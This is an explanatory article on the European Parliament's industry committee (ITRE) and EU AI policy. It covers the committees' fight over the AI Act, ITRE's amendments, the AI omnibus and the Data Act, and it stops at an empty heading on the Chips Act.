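# The European Parliament's Industry, Research and Energy Committee (ITRE) and EU AI policy

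## What is the ITRE committee, and what can it decide about AI?

The Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) is one of the 22 standing committees of the European Parliament, the directly elected assembly of the European Union. It prepares Parliament's positions on industry, research, energy, telecommunications and cybersecurity. Artificial intelligence involves most of those fields because EU law treats it both as a product that needs safety rules and as an industry that needs data, chips, electricity and research funding.

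ITRE has had a supporting role in writing the safety rules for AI. In 2021 it tried to take the lead on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, but Parliament gave the lead to two other committees. ITRE has had more say over the data, chips, cybersecurity and research that AI developers depend on, because it has led Parliament's work on many of the EU laws and spending programmes in those areas.

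### Remit, members and chairs

Parliament sets each committee's remit in an annex to its Rules of Procedure. In the edition that the European Parliament (2023) issued while its members were still working on the AI Act, ITRE's remit has seven points. Much of it concerns energy, from the internal energy market to nuclear waste, and one point covers space policy. AI falls under the remaining points, which make ITRE responsible for industrial policy and "the application of new technologies", including measures for small and medium-sized firms. They also cover research and innovation policy, as well as information technology and communications networks, including their security and the work of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

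The entry does not mention AI, and neither does the one for the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), which covers the free movement of goods, the harmonisation of technical standards and the Digital Single Market. A proposal on AI can therefore be seen as technology policy, which ITRE handles, or as market rules, which IMCO handles. The European Commission, the EU's executive, framed the AI Act as market rules, and the Act's full title includes the phrase "harmonised rules on artificial intelligence".

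ITRE has 90 seats in the 2024–2029 term, which makes it one of Parliament's two largest committees. In July 2026 it had 89 members. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) held 24 seats, the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) 17, the liberal Renew group 10, the Greens seven and The Left six. The groups to the right of the EPP were Patriots for Europe with 11 seats, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) with 10 and Europe of Sovereign Nations with three. One member belonged to no group. This distribution favours the EPP, which can form a majority with S&D and Renew (51 votes) or with the Patriots and ECR (45 votes, a bare majority if every member votes).

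The EPP has also supplied every chair since 2009. Jerzy Buzek, a former Polish prime minister, held the post from 2014 to 2019. Adina-Ioana Vălean of Romania followed for a few months in 2019. Cristian Bușoi, also from Romania, then chaired the committee until 2024, throughout the passage of the AI Act. Borys Budka of Poland took over in July 2024. Polskie Radio's *Borys Budka elected Chair of European Parliament ITRE Committee* lists his vice-chairs as Tsvetelina Penkova and Giorgio Gori for the Socialists, Elena Donazzan for the ECR and Yvan Verougstraete for Renew.

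### What a committee can do with a proposal

Most EU laws begin as a Commission proposal. Parliament's President refers the proposal to a lead committee, which appoints one of its members as rapporteur to draft Parliament's amendments. The other political groups name "shadow" rapporteurs, who negotiate over the draft. After the committee votes, Parliament's negotiators usually meet the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, in closed talks called trilogues. Parliament as a whole and the Council must then adopt the same text.

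Being the lead committee matters because its rapporteur heads Parliament's team in the trilogue and its chair or a vice-chair presides over that team, according to *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure* (Mańko, 2024), written for Parliament's research service. Committees can also lead together, with a single draft report and a joint vote. ITRE and the transport committee held a joint vote on 10 November 2026 on the Connecting Europe Facility, an infrastructure fund, according to the European Parliament's *Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* page.

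A committee that isn't leading on a proposal can send the lead committee an opinion, which consists of amendments to the proposal. The lead committee must vote on these amendments but can reject them. Until July 2024, some committees had a stronger role as an "associated committee", with protected rights over parts of a text. ITRE had that status on the AI Act.

Committees can also act without a proposal. In an own-initiative report, ITRE sets out what it thinks the EU should do, and Parliament may adopt the report as a resolution, which has no legal force. Parliament can also formally ask the Commission to propose a law. The Commission has agreed to answer within three months, but it may decline.

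ITRE is weaker still under the consultation procedure. The Council decides after hearing Parliament, which has no veto, so ministers can accept or ignore the committee's amendments. The regulation establishing EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, went through Parliament under this procedure.

### The 2021 contest over the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. On 8 June Parliament announced in plenary that the file would go to IMCO. The Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) and ITRE each challenged IMCO for the lead. The Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) wanted to lead jointly, and the culture committee (CULT) asked to be an associated committee. IMCO's chair wrote to defend the committee's claim, and negotiations between the committees failed.

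The Conference of Committee Chairs made a recommendation on the dispute on 8 October, and the Conference of Presidents, where the leaders of the political groups sit, decided it on 1 December. IMCO's staff kept a log of the dispute, which appears in English in the European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022), the Finnish edition of the committee's minutes for 25 January 2022.

| Committee | Its request | Committee chairs, 8 October | Group leaders, 1 December |
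|---|---|---|---|
| IMCO | Keep the lead | Joint lead with JURI | Joint lead with LIBE |
| LIBE | Joint lead | Associated, shared competences | Joint lead with IMCO |
| JURI | The lead | Joint lead with IMCO | Associated, exclusive and shared competences |
| ITRE | The lead | Associated, exclusive and shared competences | Associated, exclusive and shared competences |
| CULT | Association | Associated, shared competences | Associated, shared competences |

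The group leaders gave LIBE the place that the chairs had recommended for JURI. ITRE's position did not change between October and December, because both bodies rejected its claim to lead and offered it the same consolation. The group leaders did not routinely overrule the chairs. A week earlier they had endorsed the chairs' recommendations in two other disputes involving IMCO, over machinery products and consumer credit, according to the European Parliament's *Protokol* (2021), the Danish edition of IMCO's minutes for 1 December. IMCO's members were still waiting that morning for a ruling on the AI Act. It came in the evening, after seven months of dispute, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021).

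ITRE had won the rights set out in the old Rule 57, whose full text appears, marked as deleted, in the European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament's Rules of Procedure implementing the parliamentary reform 'Parliament 2024'* (2024). On matters within ITRE's exclusive competence, the lead committees, IMCO and LIBE, had to accept its amendments without a vote, and if they refused, ITRE could table them directly in plenary. On shared matters, the lead committees could vote ITRE's amendments down, but ITRE could again take them to plenary. The committees also had to agree on the timetable, and their rapporteurs had to try to agree on the texts.

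These rights gave an associated committee real influence over Parliament's opening position, but less in the trilogue, where that position is negotiated. Rule 57 guaranteed its rapporteur a place in Parliament's delegation only in conciliation, a rare late stage that follows if two readings fail to produce a law.

IMCO's log lists the categories of competence without the article numbers, so ITRE's exclusive share is hard to determine. JURI's is clearer. Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2022) listed transparency requirements and human supervision of AI systems among its exclusive subjects. The best evidence for ITRE's share is the committee's own opinion, the European Parliament's *Udtalelse fra Udvalget om Industri, Forskning og Energi* (2022), in its Danish edition. The rapporteur, Eva Maydell of the Bulgarian EPP, wrote that the text dealt mainly with matters in ITRE's remit. She paid much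 attention to Article 55, on measures for small providers, and to standards for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and data. ITRE's remit includes small firms and cybersecurity, so judging by subject matter, the articles on them were probably its exclusive competence. However, Maydell also addressed wider questions, such as competitiveness and sustainability, that were not exclusive to ITRE.

ITRE finished its opinion almost a year before the main report. Maydell's draft, the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), is dated 3 March 2022. ITRE adopted the final text on 14 June by 61 votes to 2, according to Agence Europe's *Eva Maydell's opinion report on artificial intelligence adopted in European Parliament committee* (2022). The joint report of IMCO and LIBE followed on 22 May 2023. Its cover lists Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache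 as rapporteurs, with Maydell below them as rapporteur for an associated committee (European Parliament, 2023).

In the same months, ITRE and IMCO had a similar dispute with their roles reversed. ITRE had the lead on the European Digital Identity, a proposal for digital wallets that people could use across the EU, and IMCO wanted exclusive and shared competences. ITRE offered IMCO two provisions on accessibility and later repeated the offer. The committees settled on 27 October 2021, when IMCO obtained exclusive competence over accessibility and mutual recognition and shared competence over the provisions on wallets. Evidently, a lead committee could hold out for months over a few articles, as both ITRE and IMCO did.

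Committees have disputed responsibility even for texts without legal force. When ITRE asked in July 2021 to write an own-initiative report on industrial strategy, IMCO and the trade and transport committees all asked to be associated with the work. In January 2022, the chair of the Conference of Committee Chairs recommended that ITRE keep the report and invite the other three committees' rapporteurs to its meetings with the shadow rapporteurs.

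### New rules, and the dispute over the AI omnibus

The delay to the AI Act became an argument for changing how Parliament settles committee disputes. Table.Media's *New rules to prevent committee disputes over dossiers* (2022) opened with it as the example of what should not happen again. In June 2023 Parliament voted 607 to 11 for fixed deadlines, set out in the European Parliament's *EP Rules of Procedure* (2023). Under these rules, committees had two weeks to raise a conflict. The committee chairs then made a recommendation, which took effect automatically if the group leaders failed to decide within six weeks. In the AI Act dispute, that deadline would have expired around 19 November 2021. Unless the leaders had acted sooner, JURI would have led jointly with IMCO, and LIBE would have shared responsibility for some articles.

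A larger reform took effect on 16 July 2024, the first day of the current term. The President can now refer a proposal to as many as three committees jointly from the start. A committee or political group that disagrees has two weeks to object, and must give written reasons and propose an alternative. If a subject belongs to more than three committees and none has the better claim, Parliament can set up a temporary legislative committee as a last resort. Mańko notes that no other committee may then send an opinion.

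For ITRE the larger change was the end of associated committees. It can no longer oblige a lead committee to accept an amendment. In return, ordinary opinions carry more weight than they did:

- ITRE can table in plenary the amendments that a lead committee has rejected, which the old rules on opinions forbade.
- Its rapporteur has a right to attend the shadows' meetings and the meetings that prepare trilogues, in an advisory capacity and only at first reading.
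- It can demand a plenary vote on whether a lead committee may open negotiations.

A joint lead has also become easier to justify. The old rule required a question of major importance whose subject fell "indissociably" within several committees' competences. The current rule requires only that two or three committees are competent and none prevails. If the AI Act were proposed today, ITRE could plausibly ask to join as a third lead committee. If that request failed, ITRE could only give an opinion.

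The reform reduced the powers of lead committees over spending programmes. The Committee on Budgets may now assess any proposal that affects the EU budget and attach amendments on its financing. The lead committee cannot amend the financing aspects, and the budget committee's rapporteur joins the trilogue team. ITRE leads on large research and industry funds, so the restriction applies to some of its most important files.

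The rule numbers have also changed, which can mislead readers of older documents. In papers on the AI Act, "Rule 57" refers to association and "Rule 58" to a joint lead. In the July 2025 edition of the rules (European Parliament, 2025), Rule 57 covers ordinary opinions and Rule 59 covers joint committees.

AI soon caused another dispute under the new system. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus to amend the AI Act and postpone some of its rules, and committees disagreed over who should lead on it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Committees' dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*, reported on 17 December that Parliament had confirmed the original arrangement, a joint lead for IMCO and LIBE. It is unclear whether ITRE was among the challengers. The outcome was the same as in 2021, and Parliament reached it in about a month.

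IMCO and LIBE approved their report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its first-reading position on 16 June, less than seven months after the proposal, which was less time than it had taken in 2021 to decide which committees were in charge.

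### The special committee on AI and the commissioners' hearings

From 2020 to 2022 ITRE also competed for attention with the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA). Klaus Welle, then Parliament's secretary-general, and Antonio Tajani, a former President of Parliament, came up with the idea of special committees on major current issues. The three largest groups divided the chairs among themselves, and Renew got the one for AI. Petitjean and Fontana, in *Artificial intelligence paralyses discussions on European Parliament special committees*, described the dispute over the committee's scope in March 2020, when the groups already had many own-initiative reports on digital policy in progress. The Socialists wanted a committee on AI alone, while Renew wanted one on digital affairs in general, and the eventual name refers to both.

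AIDA could write only non-legislative reports, so it could not amend the AI Act or send negotiators to a trilogue. It studied subjects that ITRE regarded as its own, such as the use of new technologies in industry. It finished its work in March 2022, the month of Maydell's draft opinion. AIDA influenced the law mostly through its members. Tudorache, the Renew member who chaired it, was also LIBE's rapporteur on the AI Act, so he took part in the negotiations that ITRE had wanted to lead.

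ITRE also has leverage through the hearings of future commissioners. Before Parliament votes on a new Commission, its committees question each nominee in their field. Members use these sessions, which Parliament renamed "confirmation hearings" in 2024, to extract public promises on coming laws. No court will enforce these promises, but a committee can also refuse a nominee. In October 2019, members of ITRE and IMCO turned down Sylvie Goulard, France's first choice for the internal market portfolio, which included digital policy. Thierry Breton got the job instead and held it when the Commission proposed the AI Act. In November 2024, the same two committees questioned Henna Virkkunen, who is now the commissioner in charge of technology policy.

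## What did ITRE want from EU rules on AI, and how much did it get?

ITRE wanted AI rules that small firms could afford to follow, and public help for the firms that had to comply. It got part of what it wanted. Its clearest success is Article 15 of the AI Act, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which contains phrases the committee adopted in 2022. Its largest proposal, an EU programme of regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings in which firms test AI systems before selling them), did not become law.

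### The resolutions of 2017 to 2020

ITRE made its early requests in non-binding texts. It gave an opinion on Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robots, on which JURI led. In that resolution, Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed such a status.

Two years later ITRE wrote its own report, with Ashley Fox, a British Conservative in the ECR group, as rapporteur. Parliament adopted it as a resolution on 12 February 2019 by 572 votes to 54, with 45 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*. Much of the resolution was about money and skills. Members welcomed the €2.5 billion the Commission planned to spend on AI through the Digital Europe programme. They wanted public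 support to go to sectors where European industry could lead, such as health, energy, transport and farming. They also wanted schools to teach coding from the early years, and governments to retrain workers in the industries that automation would affect most.

Members asked the Commission to ensure that AI applications did not combine data from various sources without people's consent. They also wanted people to be able to live offline without facing discrimination for it, and companies to follow an ethical charter. They asked the Commission to propose penalties for personalised content that distorts people's perception of reality, for example before an election.

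Members were less consistent about regulation. They advised caution about a comprehensive AI law, because "AI" covers so many products, and thought that rules for each sector could be more precise. But they also asked the Commission and governments to consider a European agency that would classify algorithms by risk, investigate suspected violations of human rights, and approve or reject uses in sensitive fields such as private health care. An agency with a veto over products would need a fairly comprehensive law to authorize it. The European Parliament's summary of the version that ITRE adopted already includes the agency, so it wasn't added later in plenary.

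The Commission did not follow the advice to be cautious. It published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and in April 2021 proposed the AI Act, which covered almost every sector in one regulation. The proposal partly exempted cars, aircraft, trains and some other products with their own safety laws, to which the new requirements would apply only through later changes to those laws. The Commission also proposed a board of national authorities instead of an agency.

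By then Parliament had become less cautious too. In October 2020 it adopted three AI resolutions that JURI had drafted, on ethics, liability and intellectual property. In the ethics resolution, it formally asked the Commission to propose a regulation.

### What ITRE asked for in the AI Act

The Commission's proposal placed most obligations on the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, the firm that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. The provider would have to meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity before selling the system. ITRE proposed 83 amendments in its *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (European Parliament, 14 June 2022).

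ITRE first sought to change the definition of AI. The Commission had defined it as software made with any of the techniques in an annex, which ranged from machine learning to statistical methods. ITRE preferred wording close to that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. ITRE's version defined an AI system as a "machine-based system" that pursues human-defined objectives, with varying autonomy, by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. Maydell, the committee's rapporteur, argued that businesses should not have to deal with different definitions inside and outside the EU. The change was incomplete, because the committee removed the annex from the definition but kept the annex itself and even amended an entry.

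ITRE also wanted to exempt research activities that do not lead to a product on the market, and systems built solely for scientific research "in the general interest of the Union".

ITRE's most significant concession to industry was on data. The Commission wanted the data used to train and test high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Maydell objected that no data set is perfect and that incomplete data can still be valuable. ITRE proposed that providers use their "best possible efforts" to make data relevant and representative and to check it for errors. A careful provider whose data still contained errors would have broken the law under the Commission's wording, but under ITRE's it could defend itself by showing what it had done. ITRE's version also let providers rely on assurances from the third parties that collected their data.

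The proposal required an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but ITRE saw that Europe had no agreed way of measuring either. The committee wanted the new board of national authorities to bring together measurement and benchmarking bodies and issue non-binding guidance. It also gave ENISA a role in addressing new security problems and expanded the list of attacks that providers must guard against, including "model poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with a ready-made component that a developer then uses in training.

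The sandbox programme took up a new annex. The Commission would run it with the member states, and participants would get help with compliance, access to testing facilities and lists of investors. One type of sandbox would serve AI in physical products, and another would serve stand-alone software. The aim was to have firms build compliance into a system at the design stage. Maydell also wanted common rules so that companies could not choose the country with the loosest sandbox.

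Small firms appear throughout the opinion. ITRE wanted those established in the EU to have priority access to sandboxes, and it wanted conformity assessment fees to reflect a firm's stage of development as well as its size. It also wanted the Commission to review compliance costs regularly and fund small firms' participation in writing technical standards. Companies that had recently outgrown the "small" category would keep access to guidance for a time. The committee also proposed an advisory council of people from industry, research and civil society, with members from every EU country.

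Some of ITRE's changes would have added to companies' obligations. ITRE wanted organisations that use high-risk systems to register each use separately in an EU database, whereas the Commission had asked only providers to register their systems. Firms that had developed a system outside the EU would have to prove that they had met EU obligations at every stage, from design to testing. ITRE also widened the definition of a "serious incident", which providers must report, to include serious damage to a person's fundamental rights. In a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of a law), it added that high-risk AI should come with security patches for the lifetime of the product.

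### How the committee changed Maydell's draft

Maydell's draft of March 2022 was friendlier to industry than the text that ITRE adopted three months later. It contained 126 amendments and sought to change many more articles of the Act. The adopted opinion contains no amendments on fines, human oversight or the list of high-risk uses, all of which Maydell had tried to change. The committee may have rejected some of her ideas on their merits, or it may have dropped them because they concerned articles outside its competence.

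The largest omission is general-purpose AI. The Act's requirements depend on a system's "intended purpose", so a system for screening job applicants is high-risk while a translation tool usually is not. Maydell reasoned that a general-purpose system has no intended purpose until someone gives it one. In the draft the European Parliament published, selling such a system would not by itself bring it under the Act. A company that built it into a high-risk product would become the provider and take on the obligations.

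This plan is weak because the company at the end of the chain is often small and cannot inspect or repair a model it did not build. Maydell saw this problem and wrote in her amendment that the original developers "shall work with users of their products" to help them comply, but she explained in her note that she was not going so far as to mandate this. She did want developers to register their general-purpose systems in the EU database. As worded, though, her amendment would have replaced the Commission's proposed database of high-risk systems with one of general-purpose systems.

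Slovenia had proposed a very similar article before her, in November 2021, when it chaired the Council's negotiations. Her version was removed from ITRE's text before the vote, and the adopted opinion has no amendment on general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six months later, and the subject became one of the main disputes in the trilogue.

In other places ITRE kept Maydell's idea but made it weaker or stronger. She had asked for a European benchmarking authority, modelled partly on France's national metrology laboratory, but the committee settled for guidance. Her note calling for the authority stayed in the introduction to the adopted text, which makes the opinion look more ambitious than it is. She had put the Commission in charge of setting up sandboxes, but the committee gave the lead to national authorities. She had also written that security measures against attacks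 on AI systems "may" include protection against manipulated training data. The committee restored the Commission's "shall" and added duties to detect and respond to attacks.

In the notes to her draft, Maydell accepted the Act's risk-based approach but thought it did too little for innovation in return for its demands. Citing the Commission's estimates, she wrote that compliance could cost a small firm with a high-risk system up to €14,500, before consultants and internal costs. She also thought the Commission had treated too many uses in hiring as high-risk, because software that screens CVs against generic criteria differs from software that decides whom to dismiss. However, screening can exclude people before any human sees their application, and the Commission had warned in its proposal that recruitment systems could perpetuate discrimination. ITRE left her change to the hiring rules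 out of its opinion.

### What became law

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, exactly a year after ITRE's vote. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) sets out the position in hundreds of amendments. Parliament approved the final Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to a European Parliament summary. The table compares five of ITRE's requests with both texts. Article numbers changed during the negotiations, so the first column uses the proposal's numbers and the third uses the Act's.

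| ITRE's request, 2022 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD-style definition of AI (Article 3) | Machine-based system, in line with the OECD | Similar, but the system must infer how to produce its outputs (Article 3) | Adopted |
| "Best possible efforts" on data (Article 10) | Data vetted for errors and as complete as possible | Data free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" (Article 10) | Altered |
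| Non-binding guidance on measuring accuracy (Article 15) | Same request, addressed to a new AI Office | Commission encourages benchmarks, with help from measurement bodies (Article 15) | Altered |
| Users register each high-risk use (Article 51) | Duty only for public bodies and the largest tech platforms | Duty only for public bodies (Article 49) | Altered |
| EU sandbox programme (Article 53 and new annex) | At least one sandbox per member state | At least one sandbox per member state (Article 57) | Dropped |

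The committee got more on sandboxes than the last row shows. It had called in a recital for sandboxes to become obligatory as a next step, and the Act requires them. The proposed advisory council became an advisory forum whose members the Commission appoints. Small firms got priority access to sandboxes and lower assessment fees, and member states must help them take part in standard-setting.

Similar wording is weak evidence that ITRE was responsible for these provisions, because other institutions wanted many of the same things. The phrase about data in the final Act is closer to the Council's position of December 2022 than to ITRE's. The origin of the research exemption is even less certain. IMCO and LIBE included one in their 2023 report, and the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises it in words close to ITRE's recital. But Slovenia had proposed nearly the same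 recital in the Council before Maydell wrote her draft. The OECD definition also had wide support, and GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers, noted Parliament's move towards it without linking the move to any committee.

Some of Maydell's ideas became law even though ITRE had left them out of its opinion, so the opinion cannot have been their source. Her draft required providers to keep a system's logs for at least six months, and so does the Act. She also wanted lower fines for poor data than for prohibited practices, and the Act has those too.

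The evidence of ITRE's influence is strongest in Article 15. Parliament's 2023 position repeated most of the committee's amendments to that article almost word for word, including the principle of "security by design and by default". In the trilogue, negotiators dropped that principle from Article 15 but kept, with small changes, the sentence listing attacks that ITRE had adopted in June 2022 after toughening its rapporteur's version. It requires providers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that include model poisoning. Cybersecurity is in ITRE's remit, so IMCO and LIBE may have had to accept these amendments without a vote. They had more freedom on the definition of AI, which Maydell's draft describes as a shared competence.

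On general-purpose AI, the Act went well beyond anything ITRE had considered. A separate chapter, which has applied since August 2025, sets duties for the developers of general-purpose models. Elsewhere, the Act still reflects part of Maydell's reasoning, since a company that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the system's provider. But the original developer now has obligations as well.

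### The AI omnibus

The Commission reopened the Act for practical reasons in November 2025, before most of it applied. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) lists delays in naming national authorities and in producing the technical standards that providers would use to show compliance. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Several of ITRE's 2022 amendments dealt with how Europe should write these standards, but they mainly concerned who should take part rather than speed.

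ITRE had little formal part in the omnibus. It discussed the whole digital package with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen on 3 December 2025, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs prepare ground for delicate debate on digital simplification ‘omnibus’*. The rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari (EPP) for IMCO and Michael McNamara (Renew) for LIBE, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists opinions from the transport, culture and legal affairs committees but none from ITRE, although it could have sent one under the new rules.

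The main change was to the timetable:

- The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.
- The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
- Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, also a year later than planned.

The omnibus also banned tools that create fake nude images of people and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Makers of machinery no longer face overlapping product safety rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

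Parliament's opening position on the omnibus, adopted on 26 March 2026, resembles ITRE's 2022 opinion in several ways. ITRE had wanted a component to count as safety-related only if it performed a safety function and its failure was dangerous. Parliament excluded functions that serve only convenience or performance, as long as their failure would not directly endanger anyone. It also extended help for small firms to somewhat larger ones, whereas ITRE had asked for a transition period for growing companies. Parliament wanted high-risk systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, to count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the same extent. ITRE had worked on similar shortcuts for certified systems. ITRE gave no opinion on the omnibus, so these parallels probably reflect a wider shift in Parliament towards easing compliance.

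Support for the omnibus shrank during the negotiations. Parliament backed its opening position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to a European Parliament summary. It approved the final deal in June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

Critics who think the Act requires too much of companies were not satisfied either. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that Brussels had only given itself more time. That fairly describes the high-risk rules, where the biggest change is the delay, but it leaves out the new bans and the relief for machinery makers. Whether the extra time helps depends largely on the missing standards. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

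## Which laws on data, chips, cybersecurity and energy has ITRE led, and how do they affect AI?

ITRE led the Data Act, which gives firms a new way to obtain industrial data, and the Cyber Resilience Act, which can save some AI providers from proving twice that their products meet EU cybersecurity requirements. It also led the Chips Act, which has so far done little to increase the supply of the advanced chips that train AI models.

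| Law | ITRE's rapporteur | Relevance to AI | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Act (2019) | Angelika Niebler, EPP | ENISA's mandate and security certificates | In force, with a replacement before Parliament |
| Data Governance Act (2022) | Angelika Niebler, EPP | Re-use of sensitive public-sector data | In force, but the digital omnibus would repeal it |
| Data Act (2023) | Pilar del Castillo Vera, EPP | Access to data from connected products | In force, but the digital omnibus would amend it |
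| Chips Act (2023) | Dan Nica, S&D | Support for chip research and factories | In force, with a replacement proposed in June |
| Energy Efficiency Directive (2023 recast) | Niels Fuglsang, S&D | Energy reporting by data centres | In force |
| Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | Nicola Danti, Renew | Security of software and devices | In force, with most duties starting in December 2027 |

### The Data Governance Act and the Data Act

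ITRE first set out its position on data in an own-initiative report by Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, a Finnish Socialist. Parliament adopted it as a resolution on 25 March 2021, in response to the European strategy for data, the Commission's plan for a single market in data. Members urged the Commission to propose a data act that would increase the flow of data among businesses and between businesses and governments, on fair terms.

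By then the committee was already working on the Data Governance Act, which the Commission had proposed in November 2020. The Act sets conditions for re-using public-sector data that authorities cannot simply publish, such as health records or files containing trade secrets. These conditions can include removing names or working inside a secure computer system. A company could train a diagnostic model on hospital records this way, but only if the authority agreed, because the Act gives nobody a right to the data. The Act also restricts exclusive deals, in which an authority supplies a single company, and limits them to 12 months. The Commission had proposed a limit of three years.

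The Data Act is more important for AI. It covers connected products that record how they work and how people use them, such as cars, tractors, factory machines and smart watches. Manufacturers usually controlled these records because only they had technical access. Del Castillo Vera, the rapporteur, told Parliament in March 2023 that the development of AI and other digital technologies was "inextricably linked" to the availability of data, according to the European Parliament's *Duomenų aktas* (2023), the Lithuanian edition of the debate.

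The committees' roles were the reverse of those on the AI Act. ITRE led, while IMCO, JURI and LIBE were associated committees, according to the European Parliament's *Data Act* (2023), the report that ITRE sent to plenary. Parliament approved the final law on 9 November 2023 by 481 votes to 31, with 71 abstentions, according to a European Parliament summary. It has applied since 12 September 2025 and opens data to three groups:

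- Users, meaning the people or firms that own, rent or lease a product, can obtain its data free of charge.
- Other companies can obtain the data if the user asks the manufacturer to share it. The largest online platforms, which EU law calls "gatekeepers", cannot.
- Public authorities can demand data from companies in cases of exceptional need, such as a natural disaster.

The manufacturer itself now needs a contract with the user before it can use the product's non-personal data.

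These rights help some AI firms. A start-up that predicts when tractors will break down can now ask farmers for their machines' data instead of relying on the manufacturer's goodwill. But it needs each farmer's agreement, can use the data only for the purposes that farmer agreed to, and can't use it to build a rival tractor. The Act does little for developers of language models, because it covers sensor readings and similar records but not the text, pictures and video that people create with their devices.

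Manufacturers feared that competitors would use the new rights to copy their products. Members of Parliament secured a clear definition of trade secrets and of who holds them, according to the European Parliament's *Parliament backs plans for better access to, and use of, data*. Under the final law, a manufacturer can refuse to hand over a trade secret only in exceptional circumstances, when it can show that serious economic damage is highly likely. After the March 2023 vote, the European Parliament's *Data Act* noted that members had also sought stricter conditions on government requests for data.

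### What the digital omnibus would change

In November 2025, the Commission proposed a digital omnibus that would repeal the Data Governance Act and move parts of it into the Data Act. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, manufacturers could also refuse to disclose trade secrets if there was a substantial risk of the secrets being acquired unlawfully or leaked to a country outside the EU. Public authorities could demand company data only in public emergencies.

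The proposal also covers the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It would clarify how companies can develop AI with personal data on the ground of "legitimate interests", which does not require consent but lets people object. Sensitive data, such as information about health, could remain in a training set if removing it would take disproportionate effort. The omnibus would make it easier to train AI on personal data, but the new grounds for refusal could make industrial data harder to get.

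ITRE and LIBE jointly lead on the Digital Omnibus, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. ITRE's rapporteur is Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the EPP (Table.Media, *Aura Salla is named rapporteur for the Digital Omnibus*, 2026). LIBE's rapporteur is Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Socialist.

Salla's appointment was controversial because she had lobbied for Meta between 2020 and 2023. Seven NGOs called on her to resign, according to Agence Europe's *Seven NGOs call for Aura Salla to resign as European Parliament rapporteur*. They described the choice as "highly misguided" in a letter that Transparency International EU published as *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*, but Salla kept the post.

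The two rapporteurs published a joint draft on 25 June 2026. It adds rules on data intermediaries (services that connect data holders with potential users) and on oversight of the Data Act. It also keeps most of the privacy safeguards from an earlier LIBE draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). That is some evidence against the NGOs' fears, although the draft could still change a great deal before the vote.

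Another amendment concerns digitised books and other cultural works, which are useful for training language models. Libraries and museums sometimes give a company exclusive rights if it pays to scan a collection. Communia, which campaigns for the public domain, estimated that two million out-of-copyright books are under such agreements. Its *Draft Digital Omnibus report* (2026) welcomed the rapporteurs' plan to limit these deals to ten years, or five for gatekeepers, but criticised their draft for allowing renewals and for keeping a Commission plan to let authorities set special conditions for very large companies. Communia would prefer those companies to pay more to receive the data, under the same open licence as everyone else.

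JURI could not block the Commission's plan on trade secrets, but its rapporteur wanted to soften the plan. A draft opinion (European Parliament, 2026) keeps refusing access as a last resort, after technical and contractual safeguards. Members then proposed many changes to the omnibus. *Ranking*, by noyb, an Austrian group that brings privacy cases, analysed more than 1,000 amendments on privacy alone.

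The Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that a data set without names might fall outside the GDPR for a company that could not identify the people in it. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that governments rejected this. The EU's data protection supervisor had warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

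Governments supported legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI training. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position, Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Rudl called the legal basis for AI training shaky and expected Parliament to agree its position in February 2027. Trilogues cannot start before then.

### The Chips Act

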